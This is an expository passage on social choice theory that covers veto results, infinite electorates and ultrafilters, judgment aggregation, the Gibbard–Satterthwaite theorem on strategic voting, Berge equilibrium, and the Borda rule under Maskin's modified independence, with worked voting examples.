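This weaker requirement allows power to be much more widely shared. Suppose 100 voters rank five alternatives without ties, and the group ranks one alternative above another only if at least 81 voters do. Otherwise the two tie. This rule never produces a cycle. A cycle would have at most five steps, and at most 19 voters would disagree with each, so at least five voters would agree with every step. That is impossible because each voter's ranking is transitive. The rule also satisfies unanimity and independence and treats all voters alike. No single voter has a veto, but any 20 voters together can block a result.

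To show that one person must have a veto, we need further conditions, such as neutrality (the rule treats all alternatives alike) and monotonicity (extra support never hurts an alternative). Suppose a rule meets these two conditions and gives nobody a veto. Then for each voter, the group overrules that voter on some pair of alternatives at some profile. Since the rule is monotone and neutral, all the other voters together can overrule that voter on any pair.

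Suppose there are as many alternatives as voters. Let voter 1 rank them in numerical order, and let each later voter move the top alternative in the previous voter's list to the bottom. With three voters, this gives Condorcet's three rankings. For any number of voters, exactly one voter opposes each step of the cycle, so if no one has a veto, the group follows every step. A neutral and monotone rule that avoids cycles must therefore give someone a veto if there are at least as many alternatives as voters. The 81-vote rule avoids cycles without giving anyone a veto because there are only five alternatives for 100 voters.

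In *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, Blau and Deb (1977) found that the veto characterises neutral, monotone rules without cycles if no voter can be indifferent. If voters can be indifferent, the veto structure is more complicated, forming a hierarchy that includes every voter.

In 1972 Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein used a different condition, positive responsiveness. If a and b tie and one voter then changes their mind in favour of a, the group must rank a above b. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein's result, as given in *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977), is that some voter must have a veto over every pair if a rule satisfies positive responsiveness, unanimity and independence and never produces a cycle. The 81-vote rule is not positively responsive, because a 50–50 tie is still a tie at 51–49.

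Without these extra conditions, a veto may cover only some of the pairs. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) shows that if there are more alternatives than voters, some voter can veto at least a certain number of pairs, which depends on the numbers of alternatives and voters. Large electorates usually have more voters than alternatives, so the result usually doesn't apply to them. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) avoids the need for more alternatives than voters by considering vetoes held by groups instead of individuals.

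A veto is much weaker than dictatorship. A voter with a veto can prevent the group from ranking *b* above *a*, but may need many others to agree before the group ranks *a* above *b*.

### Infinitely many voters

In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that with infinitely many voters, a rule can satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions without a dictator. Eastaugh (2023) notes in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* that Julian Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published a proof. Mathematical economists often use infinite populations in their models, although no real electorate is infinite.

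These rules depend on an ultrafilter, which is a family of coalitions with the following properties:

- The whole electorate is in the family, and the empty coalition is not.
- If a coalition is in the family, so is any larger coalition that contains it.
- If two coalitions are in the family, so is their overlap.
- For every coalition, either it or the set of all other voters is in the family.

When voters have no ties, any ultrafilter defines a voting rule in which the group ranks a above b if the voters who do so form a coalition in the ultrafilter. The voters who rank a above b and those who rank b above a are complementary coalitions, and exactly one of them is in the ultrafilter, so the rule gives one answer for each pair. It also satisfies unanimity and independence. If the group ranks a above b and b above c, the voters who agree with both rankings are also a coalition in the ultrafilter,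 because it contains the overlap of any two of its coalitions. These voters all rank a above c, so the group does too, and there are no cycles.

Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann proved in 1972 that if a rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except possibly the ban on dictators, its decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter. The rule has a dictator if and only if one of these coalitions contains a single voter. Every ultrafilter on a finite electorate includes a single-voter coalition, which gives another proof of Arrow's theorem. An ultrafilter on an infinite electorate need not include one.

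Suppose there are infinitely many voters, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and none of them is a dictator. Either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered voters are decisive, but not both. If we group the voters by the last three digits of their numbers, exactly one of the thousand groups is decisive, and it contains one voter in every thousand. By using more digits, we can make the decisive share as small as we like.

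Kirman and Sondermann said these rules have an "invisible dictator". The decisive coalitions converge on a point that acts like a single voter but is not in the electorate. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) places this point in a larger space, the Stone–Čech compactification, which has a point for every ultrafilter. Ultrafilters that contain a one-voter coalition correspond to actual voters, and the rest are invisible dictators.

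The actual voters have no individual power under such a rule. If a finite coalition were decisive, we could divide it until only one voter remained, who would be a dictator. So no finite coalition is decisive, and the result stays the same if any finite number of people change their votes. The rule still does not treat all voters alike. Suppose the odd-numbered voters all prefer a to b and the even-numbered voters all prefer b to a. If each odd-numbered voter swaps ballots with the next even-numbered voter, the group's decision reverses.

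Fishburn's argument starts from the absence of a dictator and shows that the electorate must be infinite. eigentaylor, in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, gives a step-by-step version. If there is no dictator, all the other voters can overrule any one voter on any pair. Suppose that any coalition of n voters can also be overruled by everyone else. Take a coalition U of n voters and another voter, v. Let v rank a above b above c, let U rank b above c above a, and let any remaining voters rank c above a above b. Only v prefers a to c, and only U prefers b to a, so the group ranks c above a above b. If v and U were the whole electorate, this would violate unanimity, since they all prefer b to c. So there must be other voters, and they have overruled n + 1 people. The same argument works for every n, so no finite number of voters is enough.

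Nobody has a procedure for using such a rule in practice. Eastaugh explains that without something like the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist but gives no way to construct them, the usual axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that every infinite electorate has one. According to Fioravanti and colleagues, H. Reiju Mihara proved in 1997 that if the voters can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, any rule that a computer could apply to each pair of alternatives has a dictator.

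### Judgments on linked questions

The same pattern appears when people answer yes-or-no questions whose answers constrain one another. Suppose three judges must decide whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable. The defendant is liable only if the first two answers are yes.

| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
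|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent, which is called the doctrinal paradox. As in Arrow's theorem, we can look for other rules that decide each question using only the answers to that question. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) identifies all such rules that also accept any unanimous answer. Under each of these rules, the court answers yes to a question if and only if every judge in a fixed set does. This set is an oligarchy in which each member can block a yes but not a no. It can include all the judges, in which case the court above answers no to every question. If it has only one member, that judge is a dictator.

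Other sets of questions force a dictator. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman found a test for this, which Mario Szegedy and Yixin Xu refined. In the form Filmus gives, if a set of linked questions allows any unanimity-respecting rule without a dictator, at least one of these simple rules must always give consistent answers:

- Three voters decide every question by majority.
- Three voters answer every question, and the group answers yes if an odd number of them do.
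- Two voters answer every question. For some questions the group needs both to say yes, and for the rest one yes is enough.

The court's questions pass the test because the two-voter rule works on them if it gives a yes only when both voters say yes. Ranking three alternatives fails the test. When a ranking is coded as answers to three yes-or-no questions, the answers are never all the same. But in Condorcet's profile, majority voting gives three yeses and the odd-number rule gives three noes, so neither produces a ranking.

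With two voters, at least two of the three questions must use the same threshold. If those two questions require both voters to say yes, the group answers no to all three questions when each voter says yes to a different one of the two and no to everything else. If one yes is enough, reversing all the voters' answers makes the group answer yes to all three. None of the simple rules works, so a rule that satisfies unanimity and independence must have a dictator, as Arrow proved.

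Blocks appear here too. Suppose voters sort objects into groups, and for each pair of objects, the rule uses only their views on whether that pair belongs together. Filmus shows that without unanimity, there is a fixed division of the objects into blocks, and the rule always separates objects from different blocks. A block of two can use any rule. In a block of three or more, the rule puts two objects together exactly when every member of a fixed set of voters does, and this set can differ from block to block. (It can also be empty, in which case the objects are always together.)

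Fioravanti and colleagues study rules under which each member of a small group can force a yes rather than block one. Each voter assigns an object to one category, but the collective result can assign it to several. For example, if one resident classifies a tree-planting proposal for a city budget under climate and another classifies it under biodiversity, the result may list it under both. The rule must consider each object separately. It can accept a category only if at least one voter chose it, and one such voter's choice must be enough to secure it. These conditions produce a "junta", a rule that accepts a category when at least one member of a fixed coalition chooses it. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, it has to accept every category that any voter chooses.

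Dictators can also arise when every question is about what must be true. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, consider statements made by repeatedly putting "necessarily" in front of a single proposition, p. What these statements mean depends on which possible situations are relevant at each step. In a small case of their theorem, there are four situations in a ring, and each statement amounts to saying that p holds in two neighbouring situations: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 1. Anyone who accepts that p holds in 1 and 2 and in 3 and 4 must accept the other two statements.

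Nagai and Ono show that links of this kind force a dictator if the group respects unanimity and treats acceptance and rejection alike. The second condition is essential in the four-situation case because, without it, the group could adopt the rule of accepting a statement only when every voter accepts it. That rule would keep the group's answers consistent and give every voter a veto over acceptance.

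## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: truthful voting and the dictator

The results so far assume that every voter's ranking is known. In an election, officials see only the ballots, and a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that this can happen under every rule that picks one winner without chance, unless the rule has a dictator or fewer than three possible winners. Their theorem does not involve group rankings, independence or unanimity, but the usual proof derives it from Arrow's theorem.

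### When a false ballot pays

A voter manipulates a social choice function by reporting a false ranking and getting a winner they prefer to the one an honest ballot would have produced. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can do this, whatever their true ranking and whatever the other ballots. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences, so the word need not imply blame.

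Mossel gives an example with two voters and a version of the Borda rule in which each alternative's score is the sum of its positions on the ballots and the lowest score wins. Voter 1 ranks the alternatives a, b, c, d from best to worst. Voter 2's true ranking is c, a, d, b.

| Voter 2's ballot | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Score of d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, d, b (true) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 | a |
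| c, d, b, a (false) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | c |

Voter 2 prefers c to a, so voter 2 gains from the false ballot. It works by moving a, the main rival to c, from second place to last. Of the 24 rankings voter 2 could report, only this one makes c the outright winner, so voter 2 would need a good idea of how voter 1 was going to vote.

Rules based on pairwise majorities have a similar weakness because of Condorcet's cycle. Take any rule for three voters that elects the alternative that beats each of the others by majority, whenever there is one. At Condorcet's profile no alternative does this, so the rule must choose a winner some other way. Suppose it chooses a. Voter 3, whose true ranking is b, c, a, can report c, b, a instead. Then c beats both a and b by two votes to one, so the rule elects c, which voter 3 prefers to a. If the rule chooses b at Condorcet's profile,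 voter 2 can gain in the same way, and if it chooses c, voter 1 can.

With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategy-proof. A voter can lie only by supporting the alternative they like less, which either leaves the result unchanged or makes it worse for the voter. The same is true of any monotone rule between two alternatives, such as one that requires a two-thirds majority to adopt a proposal. With three or more alternatives, a voter can rank their favourite first and lie about the rest, as voter 2 did under the Borda rule.

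Researchers suspected that the problem was general before anyone proved it. As Vlek recounts in *Allan Gibbard* (2009), William Vickrey conjectured in 1960 that any rule immune to manipulation must satisfy independence and never let extra support hurt an alternative. A year later Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote that a voting procedure immune to strategic voting seemed unlikely to exist, but they proved this only for a class of rules they called majority games.

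### What the theorem requires

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives a precise statement of the theorem. If a rule uses ranked ballots, without chance, to select a single alternative, then at least one of the following is true:

- Some voter can manipulate it at some profile.
- It has a dictator, who always gets their first choice among the possible winners.
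- It has at most two possible winners.

The theorem depends on how many candidates can win, not how many are on the ballot. Suppose voters rank ten candidates, but the rule always holds a majority vote between the same two and ignores the other eight. This rule is strategy-proof and has no dictator.

The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking and that the rule always picks one winner. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether voters can manipulate a rule that produces ties until we know how it breaks them. If it breaks them at random, the results for rules that use chance apply instead.

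The theorem holds whether or not voters can express indifference. If they can, a serial dictatorship is still strategy-proof, as Gibbard points out, because neither the dictator nor the voters who settle the dictator's ties can gain by lying. But a rule with a dictator is not always strategy-proof. If the other voters settled the dictator's ties by the Borda rule, they could manipulate the result whenever the dictator was indifferent among enough alternatives.

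### From strategy-proofness to Arrow's conditions

In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow checked every step of the following proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Suppose there are finitely many voters, no ranking contains ties, and a strategy-proof rule chooses among at least three alternatives, each of which wins at some profile.

First, suppose one voter changes their ballot while all the others stay the same. If the winner changes from x to y, the voter must have ranked x above y on the old ballot and y above x on the new one. If the old ballot had instead ranked y above x, a voter who truly held that ranking could gain by falsely submitting the new ballot. Likewise, if the new ballot had ranked x above y, a voter who truly held that ranking could gain by falsely submitting the old one.

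This leads to a property that Nipkow calls monotonicity. If x wins and the voters then change their ballots without moving any alternative from below x to above it, x must still win. Suppose the voters change their ballots one at a time. If one change made y win instead of x, the voter who made it would have moved y from below x to above it, which no voter did.

This form of monotonicity is demanding because it must hold even when voters rearrange the other alternatives. The Borda rule violates it. In the two-voter example, c wins when voter 2 reports c, d, b, a. If voter 2 instead reports c, a, d, b, no alternative has risen above c on either ballot, but a wins.

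The next step is to show that if every voter ranks all the members of some set S above everything else, the winner must belong to S. Choose any member of S and start from a profile where it wins. Replace the ballots one at a time with ballots that put S on top. A replacement could move the win outside S only if the new ballot ranked an alternative outside S above one inside it, and no new ballot does. In particular, if everyone ranks the same alternative first, it wins.

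It follows that y can never win if every voter ranks x above y. Suppose y won at such a profile. If we move x and y to the top of every ballot, with x first, y still wins by monotonicity, because no alternative has moved from below y to above it. But x is now first on every ballot, so x must win, which is a contradiction.

The proof derives unanimity from only two assumptions, that the rule is strategy-proof and that each alternative wins at some profile. The second is much weaker than unanimity. For example, a rule that always elects voter 1's last choice satisfies it, but when all voters submit the same ranking, this rule elects the alternative they all rank last. The rule is not strategy-proof, because voter 1 can elect their first choice by reversing their ballot.

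Arrow's theorem requires a ranking for the group, but a social choice function provides only a winner. We can construct a ranking by comparing the alternatives two at a time. To compare a and b, we move them to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and leave the other alternatives in their original order below. For example, a ballot of c, a, d, b becomes a, b, c, d. Since a and b are at the top of every ballot, one of them wins, and the group ranks that one above the other.

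This method uses a different set of altered ballots for each pair, so we have to check that the results form a ranking and satisfy Arrow's conditions:

1. Transitivity: Suppose the group ranks a above b and b above c. Move all three to the top of every ballot, so that one of them wins. If b won, it would still win after we moved c back down, so the group would have ranked b above a. If c won, it would still win after we moved a back down, so the group would have ranked c above b. So a wins, and it still wins after we move b back down. The group therefore ranks a above c.
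2. Unanimity: If every voter ranks a above b, then a is first on every altered ballot, so it wins the comparison.
3. Independence: Suppose each voter ranks a against b the same way in two profiles. Once a and b are on top, the ballots in the two profiles differ only in the order of the alternatives below. By monotonicity, the same alternative wins in both.

By Arrow's theorem, this group ranking has a dictator. We still have to show that the same voter dictates the winner under the original rule. Suppose x wins at some profile, and let y be any other alternative. If we move x and y to the top of every ballot, keeping their order, x still wins by monotonicity, so the group ranks x above y. The dictator must also rank x above y, since otherwise the group would rank y above x. This holds for every y, so x is the dictator's first choice.

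The proof also works when some alternatives can never win, as long as at least three can. If a voter moves only alternatives that can never win, the winner stays the same, because the winner can change from x to y only if the voter reverses the order of x and y. We can therefore delete those alternatives and apply the proof to the rest.

Nipkow found several omissions in an earlier version of the proof by Noam Nisan, who had called the final step "obvious", though it seems to need monotonicity. Many people regard the Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems as equivalent, in the sense that each is easy to derive from the other. Nipkow was less sure, because the computer-checked derivation above was only 20 percent shorter than a direct proof of Arrow's theorem.

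This proof derives independence and unanimity rather than assuming them. Someone who considers independence an unreasonable demand on group rankings therefore cannot reject the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for that reason. They would have to reject strategy-proofness or one of the theorem's other assumptions.

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) extends the problem of strategy-proofness to rules that produce a full ranking instead of a single winner, using a definition suited to rankings. Its main impossibility theorem applies to rules that satisfy unanimity and treat all voters alike, as nearly all standard rules do.

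The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that a rule without a dictator has at least one profile where one voter can gain by lying. That voter might still vote truthfully, and Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity among the possible reasons. The theorem does not establish how often the opportunity to gain arises, which has to be worked out using probability.

### Ballots that are not rankings

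Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use rankings, so it does not cover systems in which voters give each candidate a grade or a score. Gibbard proved a more general theorem that does cover them, and obtained the result about ranked ballots as a special case. It concerns game forms, which *Power in Game Forms* (Miller, 2007) describes as games without any information about the players' preferences. A game form specifies what each person can do and the outcome of each combination of actions. The actions might be rankings, scores, or plans for several rounds of voting.

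In a game form, no action is honest or dishonest in itself. If a voter approves of two candidates out of five, for example, we cannot tell from the ballot which of the two they prefer. Gibbard therefore replaced honesty with a dominant strategy, an action that is at least as good for the voter as any other, whatever everyone else does. A game form is straightforward if every voter has a dominant strategy for each way they might rank the outcomes. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, a person who can guarantee any possible outcome by choosing the right action.

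This follows from the result about rankings. If a game form is straightforward, each voter has a dominant strategy for every ranking they might hold. A clerk could fix one such strategy for each voter and ranking, ask the voters for their rankings, and play the corresponding strategies for them. This procedure is a social choice function. It is strategy-proof because a false ranking can only make the clerk play a different strategy, which cannot serve the voter better than a dominant one.

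The clerk's procedure also has the same possible outcomes as the game form. Suppose some combination of actions produces x, and every voter ranks x first. If the clerk replaces these actions with the voters' dominant strategies one at a time, the outcome stays x, because each dominant strategy serves its voter at least as well as the action it replaces. With at least three possible outcomes, the clerk's procedure therefore has a dictator.

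This person is also a dictator in the original game form. Suppose they play the strategy the clerk would choose for a ranking with x on top, but the others' actions produce y. If the others all ranked y first, the clerk could replace their actions with dominant strategies and the outcome would still be y. The clerk's procedure would then elect y even though its dictator ranks x first, which is impossible.

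The theorem applies to approval voting, where each voter approves of as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Suppose there are three voters, ties go to the alphabetically first candidate, and voter 1 ranks a above b above c.

| Ballots of the other two | If voter 1 approves only a | If voter 1 approves a and b |
|---|---|---|
| One approves a and b, the other only b | a wins on a tie-break | b wins |
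| One approves only c, the other b and c | c wins | b wins on a tie-break |

In the first case, candidate a wins only if voter 1 approves a and not b. In the second, a cannot win, and c wins unless voter 1 approves b. No ballot is best in both cases, so voter 1 has no dominant strategy. A voter who scores each candidate from 0 to 10 can face the same problem when deciding how many points to give b.

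Both of voter 1's ballots are honest, since on each one voter 1 approves the candidates they like best. The ballots differ only in how many candidates voter 1 approves. So the theorem shows that for some preferences, the best way to fill in a rating ballot depends on how other people vote. It does not show that voters will have to misrepresent the order of their preferences.

The converse of the theorem is false. If voter 1 may either name the winner or leave the choice to a Borda vote among the others, voter 1 is a dictator, but the others can still have reasons to vote strategically.

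### Voters who act for one another

A dominant strategy has to be best whatever the other voters do. We could instead require only that the procedure lead to suitable outcomes when voters know one another's preferences and respond to one another's actions. The usual model of this is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no individual can get a better outcome by changing only their own action. With at least three voters, this weaker requirement allows some rules that respect unanimity and have no dictator. One example, due to the economist Eric Maskin, is a king-maker procedure, in which voter 1 chooses one of the other voters as king and the king chooses the outcome.

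In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) ask what happens if people act for one another's benefit instead. They use an idea from the French mathematician Claude Berge. In a Berge equilibrium, if any one person's action stays fixed, the others cannot produce an outcome that person would prefer, even by changing all their actions together.

In some games this leads to better results than self-interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium, while mutual cooperation is the Berge equilibrium, because cooperating is the best thing each player can do for the other.

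Savva and colleagues consider rules that can select more than one acceptable outcome at a profile. A procedure implements such a rule if, at every profile, its Berge equilibria produce exactly the outcomes the rule selects. The rule is efficient if it never selects an outcome when everybody prefers another. They prove that if voters can hold any ranking without ties, every efficient rule that can be implemented in this way has a dictator, a voter whose first choice is always the only outcome selected.

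The theorem applies to two or more people and finitely many outcomes. It assumes that the people know the true profile, although the designer of the procedure does not. Efficiency is a form of unanimity, so this theorem assumes unanimity, whereas in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem unanimity follows from the assumptions.

The theorem does not require at least three alternatives, so it rules out even majority voting between a and b. Suppose some procedure implements majority voting among three people. When voter 1 prefers b and the other two prefer a, the majority choice is a, so a Berge equilibrium must produce it. The other two cannot produce b while voter 1 keeps to their equilibrium action, because in a Berge equilibrium the others cannot give voter 1 a better outcome. Voters 2 and 3 have similar actions, taken from equilibria in which each of them is in the minority.

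Now suppose all three prefer b, but each takes the action that prevents the others from producing b. The outcome is a. If we hold any one person's action fixed, the other two cannot change the outcome to b, so this is a Berge equilibrium. Because this equilibrium produces a when everyone prefers b, the procedure fails to implement majority voting.

The general proof starts the same way. If nobody is a dictator, for each person there is a profile where the rule selects something other than their first choice. Savva and colleagues show that no single alternative can be better for every person than the outcome selected at that person's profile. If there were one, combining the equilibrium actions from these profiles would give an inefficient equilibrium at some further profile, much as in the majority example.

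The people must therefore have different alternatives in mind. Suppose there are three of them, and that persons 1, 2 and 3 would have preferred a, b and c respectively to the outcomes selected at their profiles. Consider a new profile where everyone ranks these three alternatives above all others, in the following orders:

- Person 1: c, b, a
- Person 2: a, c, b
- Person 3: b, a, c

These rankings form a Condorcet cycle. Because the rule is efficient, it selects at least one of the three alternatives at this profile. Suppose it selects a. Persons 1 and 3 prefer b to a here, and person 2 preferred b to the outcome the rule selected at the earlier profile. So b is better for everyone than an outcome the rule selects at some profile, which the previous step ruled out. The argument is similar if the rule selects b or c, and it extends to any number of people.

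The king-maker procedure fails too. Suppose voter 1 is the king-maker and ranks b last, voter 2 ranks a first, and voter 3 ranks b first and a last. The rule selects both a and b, because each is the first choice of a possible king. In any Berge equilibrium that produces b, voter 1's action must guarantee b whatever the others do, since voter 1 would prefer any other outcome. Likewise, in any Berge equilibrium that produces a, voter 3's action must guarantee a. If voters 1 and 3 took both actions, the outcome would have to be both a and b, which is impossible.

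Savva and colleagues also prove that a designer can implement in Nash equilibrium any rule that is implementable in Berge equilibrium. With three or more people, some rules are implementable in Nash but not Berge equilibrium, a loss they call an "altruism tax". But the dictatorship theorem depends on allowing the full range of preferences. If the alternatives are ways of matching people in pairs, and everyone ranks staying single last, a designer can implement the set of stable matchings in Berge equilibrium.

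The theorem may be less discouraging about altruism than it sounds. In the majority example, all three people want b and could get it by changing their actions together, but Berge equilibrium considers only changes by everyone except one person. People who wanted to help one another might agree to switch. Berge equilibrium is also demanding in other ways. *Example of a finite game with no Berge equilibria at all* (2018) describes a three-player game that has none, even if the players can choose their actions at random.

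Other models of cooperation, such as Kantian equilibrium, give different results. In a Kantian equilibrium, each person considers what would happen if everyone changed their behaviour in the same proportion. According to Savva and colleagues, the economist John Roemer has shown that this kind of equilibrium can implement an efficient rule without a dictator in economies where people produce and share goods. It is still an open question whether it can do so when people may rank the alternatives in any order.

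## Unanimity-respecting rules that share influence

A rule that respects unanimity can give every voter the same influence if it gives up another of the theorems' requirements. The Borda rule gives up independence, and majority voting can guarantee a ranking if it gives up unrestricted domain. Other rules leave part of the decision to chance or select several alternatives instead of one.

### The Borda rule and independence

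With three alternatives, the Borda rule gives an alternative 2 points for each voter who ranks it first, 1 point for each who ranks it second and none for each who ranks it last. The group ranks the alternatives by their totals. If every voter ranks a above b, then a gets at least one more point than b from each of them, so the rule satisfies unanimity. It also treats all voters alike, because every ballot carries the same points.

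Suppose three voters rank a above b above c. The table gives the result for two possible rankings by the remaining two voters.

| The other two voters | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | 6 + 0 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 2 = 2 | b, a, c |
| b, a, c | 6 + 2 = 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 0 = 0 | a, b, c |

When the two voters move c to the bottom, a overtakes b, though nobody has changed how they rank a against b. This violates independence. Whether that is a fault depends on whether c's position is relevant to comparing a and b.

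The usual argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers, candidates who cannot win but whose presence changes the winner. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) gives an example based on the 2016 US Republican primaries.

| Share of voters | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
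| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins the first case with 40 percent, although 60 percent of the voters prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio splits the vote against Trump. In the second case Kasich has 60 percent of the first places, and almost any rule would put him ahead of Trump. Every voter ranks Kasich and Trump in the same order in both cases, so a rule that satisfies independence and puts Kasich ahead in the second case must also put him ahead in the first. But the Borda rule also puts Kasich ahead in both cases, so preventing this kind of vote splitting does not require full independence.

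Arrow also argued in 1963 that a rule should use only preferences we can observe, and that we cannot observe preferences about unavailable alternatives. This supports ignoring what voters think of a candidate who is not running, but not what they think of one who is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem describes a similar objection by Gerry Mackie, who uses the 2000 American presidential election as an example. Under independence, the group's ranking of Gore and Bush cannot depend on how voters ranked Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and was as relevant, in the ordinary sense of the word, as any other candidate.

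Another argument for independence concerns strategic voting. If the two voters in the Borda example really rank b above a above c, they can make b win by both pretending to prefer c to a. The political scientist Iain McLean wrote, "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability", where I stands for independence. Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended the same method for electing Holy Roman Emperors in the fifteenth century, wanted the voters to swear oaths first. However, insisting on independence would not solve the problem, because the only rules that satisfy the conditions of Arrow's theorem or the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem are dictatorships.

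Independence can also exclude information about fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a basket of fruit. To find out whether either envies the other, we have to ask how they rank the present division against one with the baskets swapped. The economist Marc Fleurbaey points out that a rule satisfying independence cannot use the answer when it compares the present division with a third one, even if only one of those two causes envy.

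### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin argues that independence is too strong because it prevents a rule from considering how strongly voters prefer one alternative to another. Rankings contain some evidence of that strength. Suppose a voter's utilities, numbers for how much the voter likes each alternative, are 10, 6 and 1, but we do not know which number belongs to which alternative. If the voter ranks c between a and b, the difference between a and b is 9. If c is last, the difference is 4, and if c is first, it is 5. Maskin proves that the expected difference is always larger when c is in between, if we have no prior reason to distinguish the alternatives.

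He therefore proposes a modified independence condition. The group must rank a and b the same way in two profiles if each voter:

- ranks a and b in the same order in both, and
- has the same number of other alternatives between them in both.

The Borda rule satisfies this condition, because the difference between the points a voter gives a and b depends only on how many places apart they are. In the five-voter example, the two voters moved c out from between b and a, so the condition allows the result to change. The condition still rules out the vote splitting in the primary example, because Rubio was never between Kasich and Trump on anyone's list, so moving him cannot change their order.

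Maskin's main theorem is that the Borda rule is the only social welfare function that satisfies modified independence, unrestricted domain and the following conditions:

- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all alternatives alike.
- If a and b tie and some voters then change in favour of a, the group ranks a above b.
- If several separate groups of voters each produce the same ranking without ties, its first choice also comes first when they all vote together.
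- As the shares of voters holding each ranking change gradually, the group cannot switch from preferring a to preferring b without passing through a tie.

Part of the proof uses Condorcet's profile, in which a third of the voters rank a above b above c, a third rank c above a above b, and a third rank b above c above a. If the group ranked a above b, treating the alternatives alike would also require it to rank b above c and c above a, which is a cycle. Ranking b above a would also lead to a cycle, so a and b must tie. Two thirds of the voters rank a one place above b, and the other third rank b two places above a.

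By modified independence, a and b also tie whenever the voters divide two to one in this way, regardless of how many in the larger group rank c first and how many rank it last. If more than two thirds rank a one place above b, a must move ahead, and if fewer do, b must. So a two-place advantage counts twice as much as a one-place advantage, as it does under the Borda rule. In the five-voter example, only three fifths rank a one place above b while the others rank b two places above a, so b comes first.

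A rule can satisfy modified independence and still make one voter a dictator. Suppose five voters rank three alternatives by the Borda rule, but voter 1's points count nine times. Whenever voter 1 ranks a above b, a gains at least 9 points on b, and the other four voters can reduce that lead by at most 8. Voter 1 is therefore a dictator, yet the rule satisfies both unanimity and modified independence. Weakening independence makes it possible to share power equally, but a rule has to do so only if it is also required to treat voters alike.

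Maskin's theorem assumes a continuum of voters, an infinite population in which only the share of voters with each preference matters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite electorates by adding a condition that limits the effect of small changes in voters' preferences. Some extra condition seems necessary with three candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for that case that satisfy modified independence and other sensible requirements but are far from the Borda rule.

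According to *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024), conditions like Maskin's leave only three possibilities for a finite electorate when there are more than three candidates: the Borda rule, its reverse, and a tie between all the candidates at every profile. Adding unanimity leaves only the Borda rule, which gives all voters equal influence. Under full independence, Wilson's theorem leaves a dictator, an inverse dictator or a permanent tie, and adding unanimity leaves only the dictator.

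### Grades instead of rankings

Voters could also supply more information than a ranking by giving each alternative a grade, such as "good" or "poor". The group can then rank the alternatives by their median grades, where the median is the middle grade when an alternative's grades are listed in order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, if the number of voters is odd and at least three, this rule satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. It compares two alternatives using only their own grades, always produces a ranking and has no dictator.

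However, the rule can disagree with the majority. Suppose voter 1 grades a good and b excellent, voter 2 grades a good and b acceptable, and voter 3 grades a terrible and b acceptable. Voters 1 and 3 prefer b, but a has the higher median grade. The rule also depends on voters using the grades in the same way. If one voter's "good" may mean the same as another's "acceptable", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies again.

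### Single-peaked preferences

Another way to avoid Arrow's conclusion is to use majority voting only where cycles cannot occur. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives lie along a line, the same for everyone, and each voter has a favourite point and likes the alternatives less the further they are from it on either side. Voters might have such preferences about how much to spend on a school, or about candidates who differ only in how left-wing they are. The encyclopedia entry uses three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge:

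| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papa | hot | warm | cold |
| Mama | cold | warm | hot |
| Baby | warm | hot | cold |

Warm beats both hot and cold by two votes to one, and hot beats cold by two to one, so the group ranks warm first, hot second and cold third.

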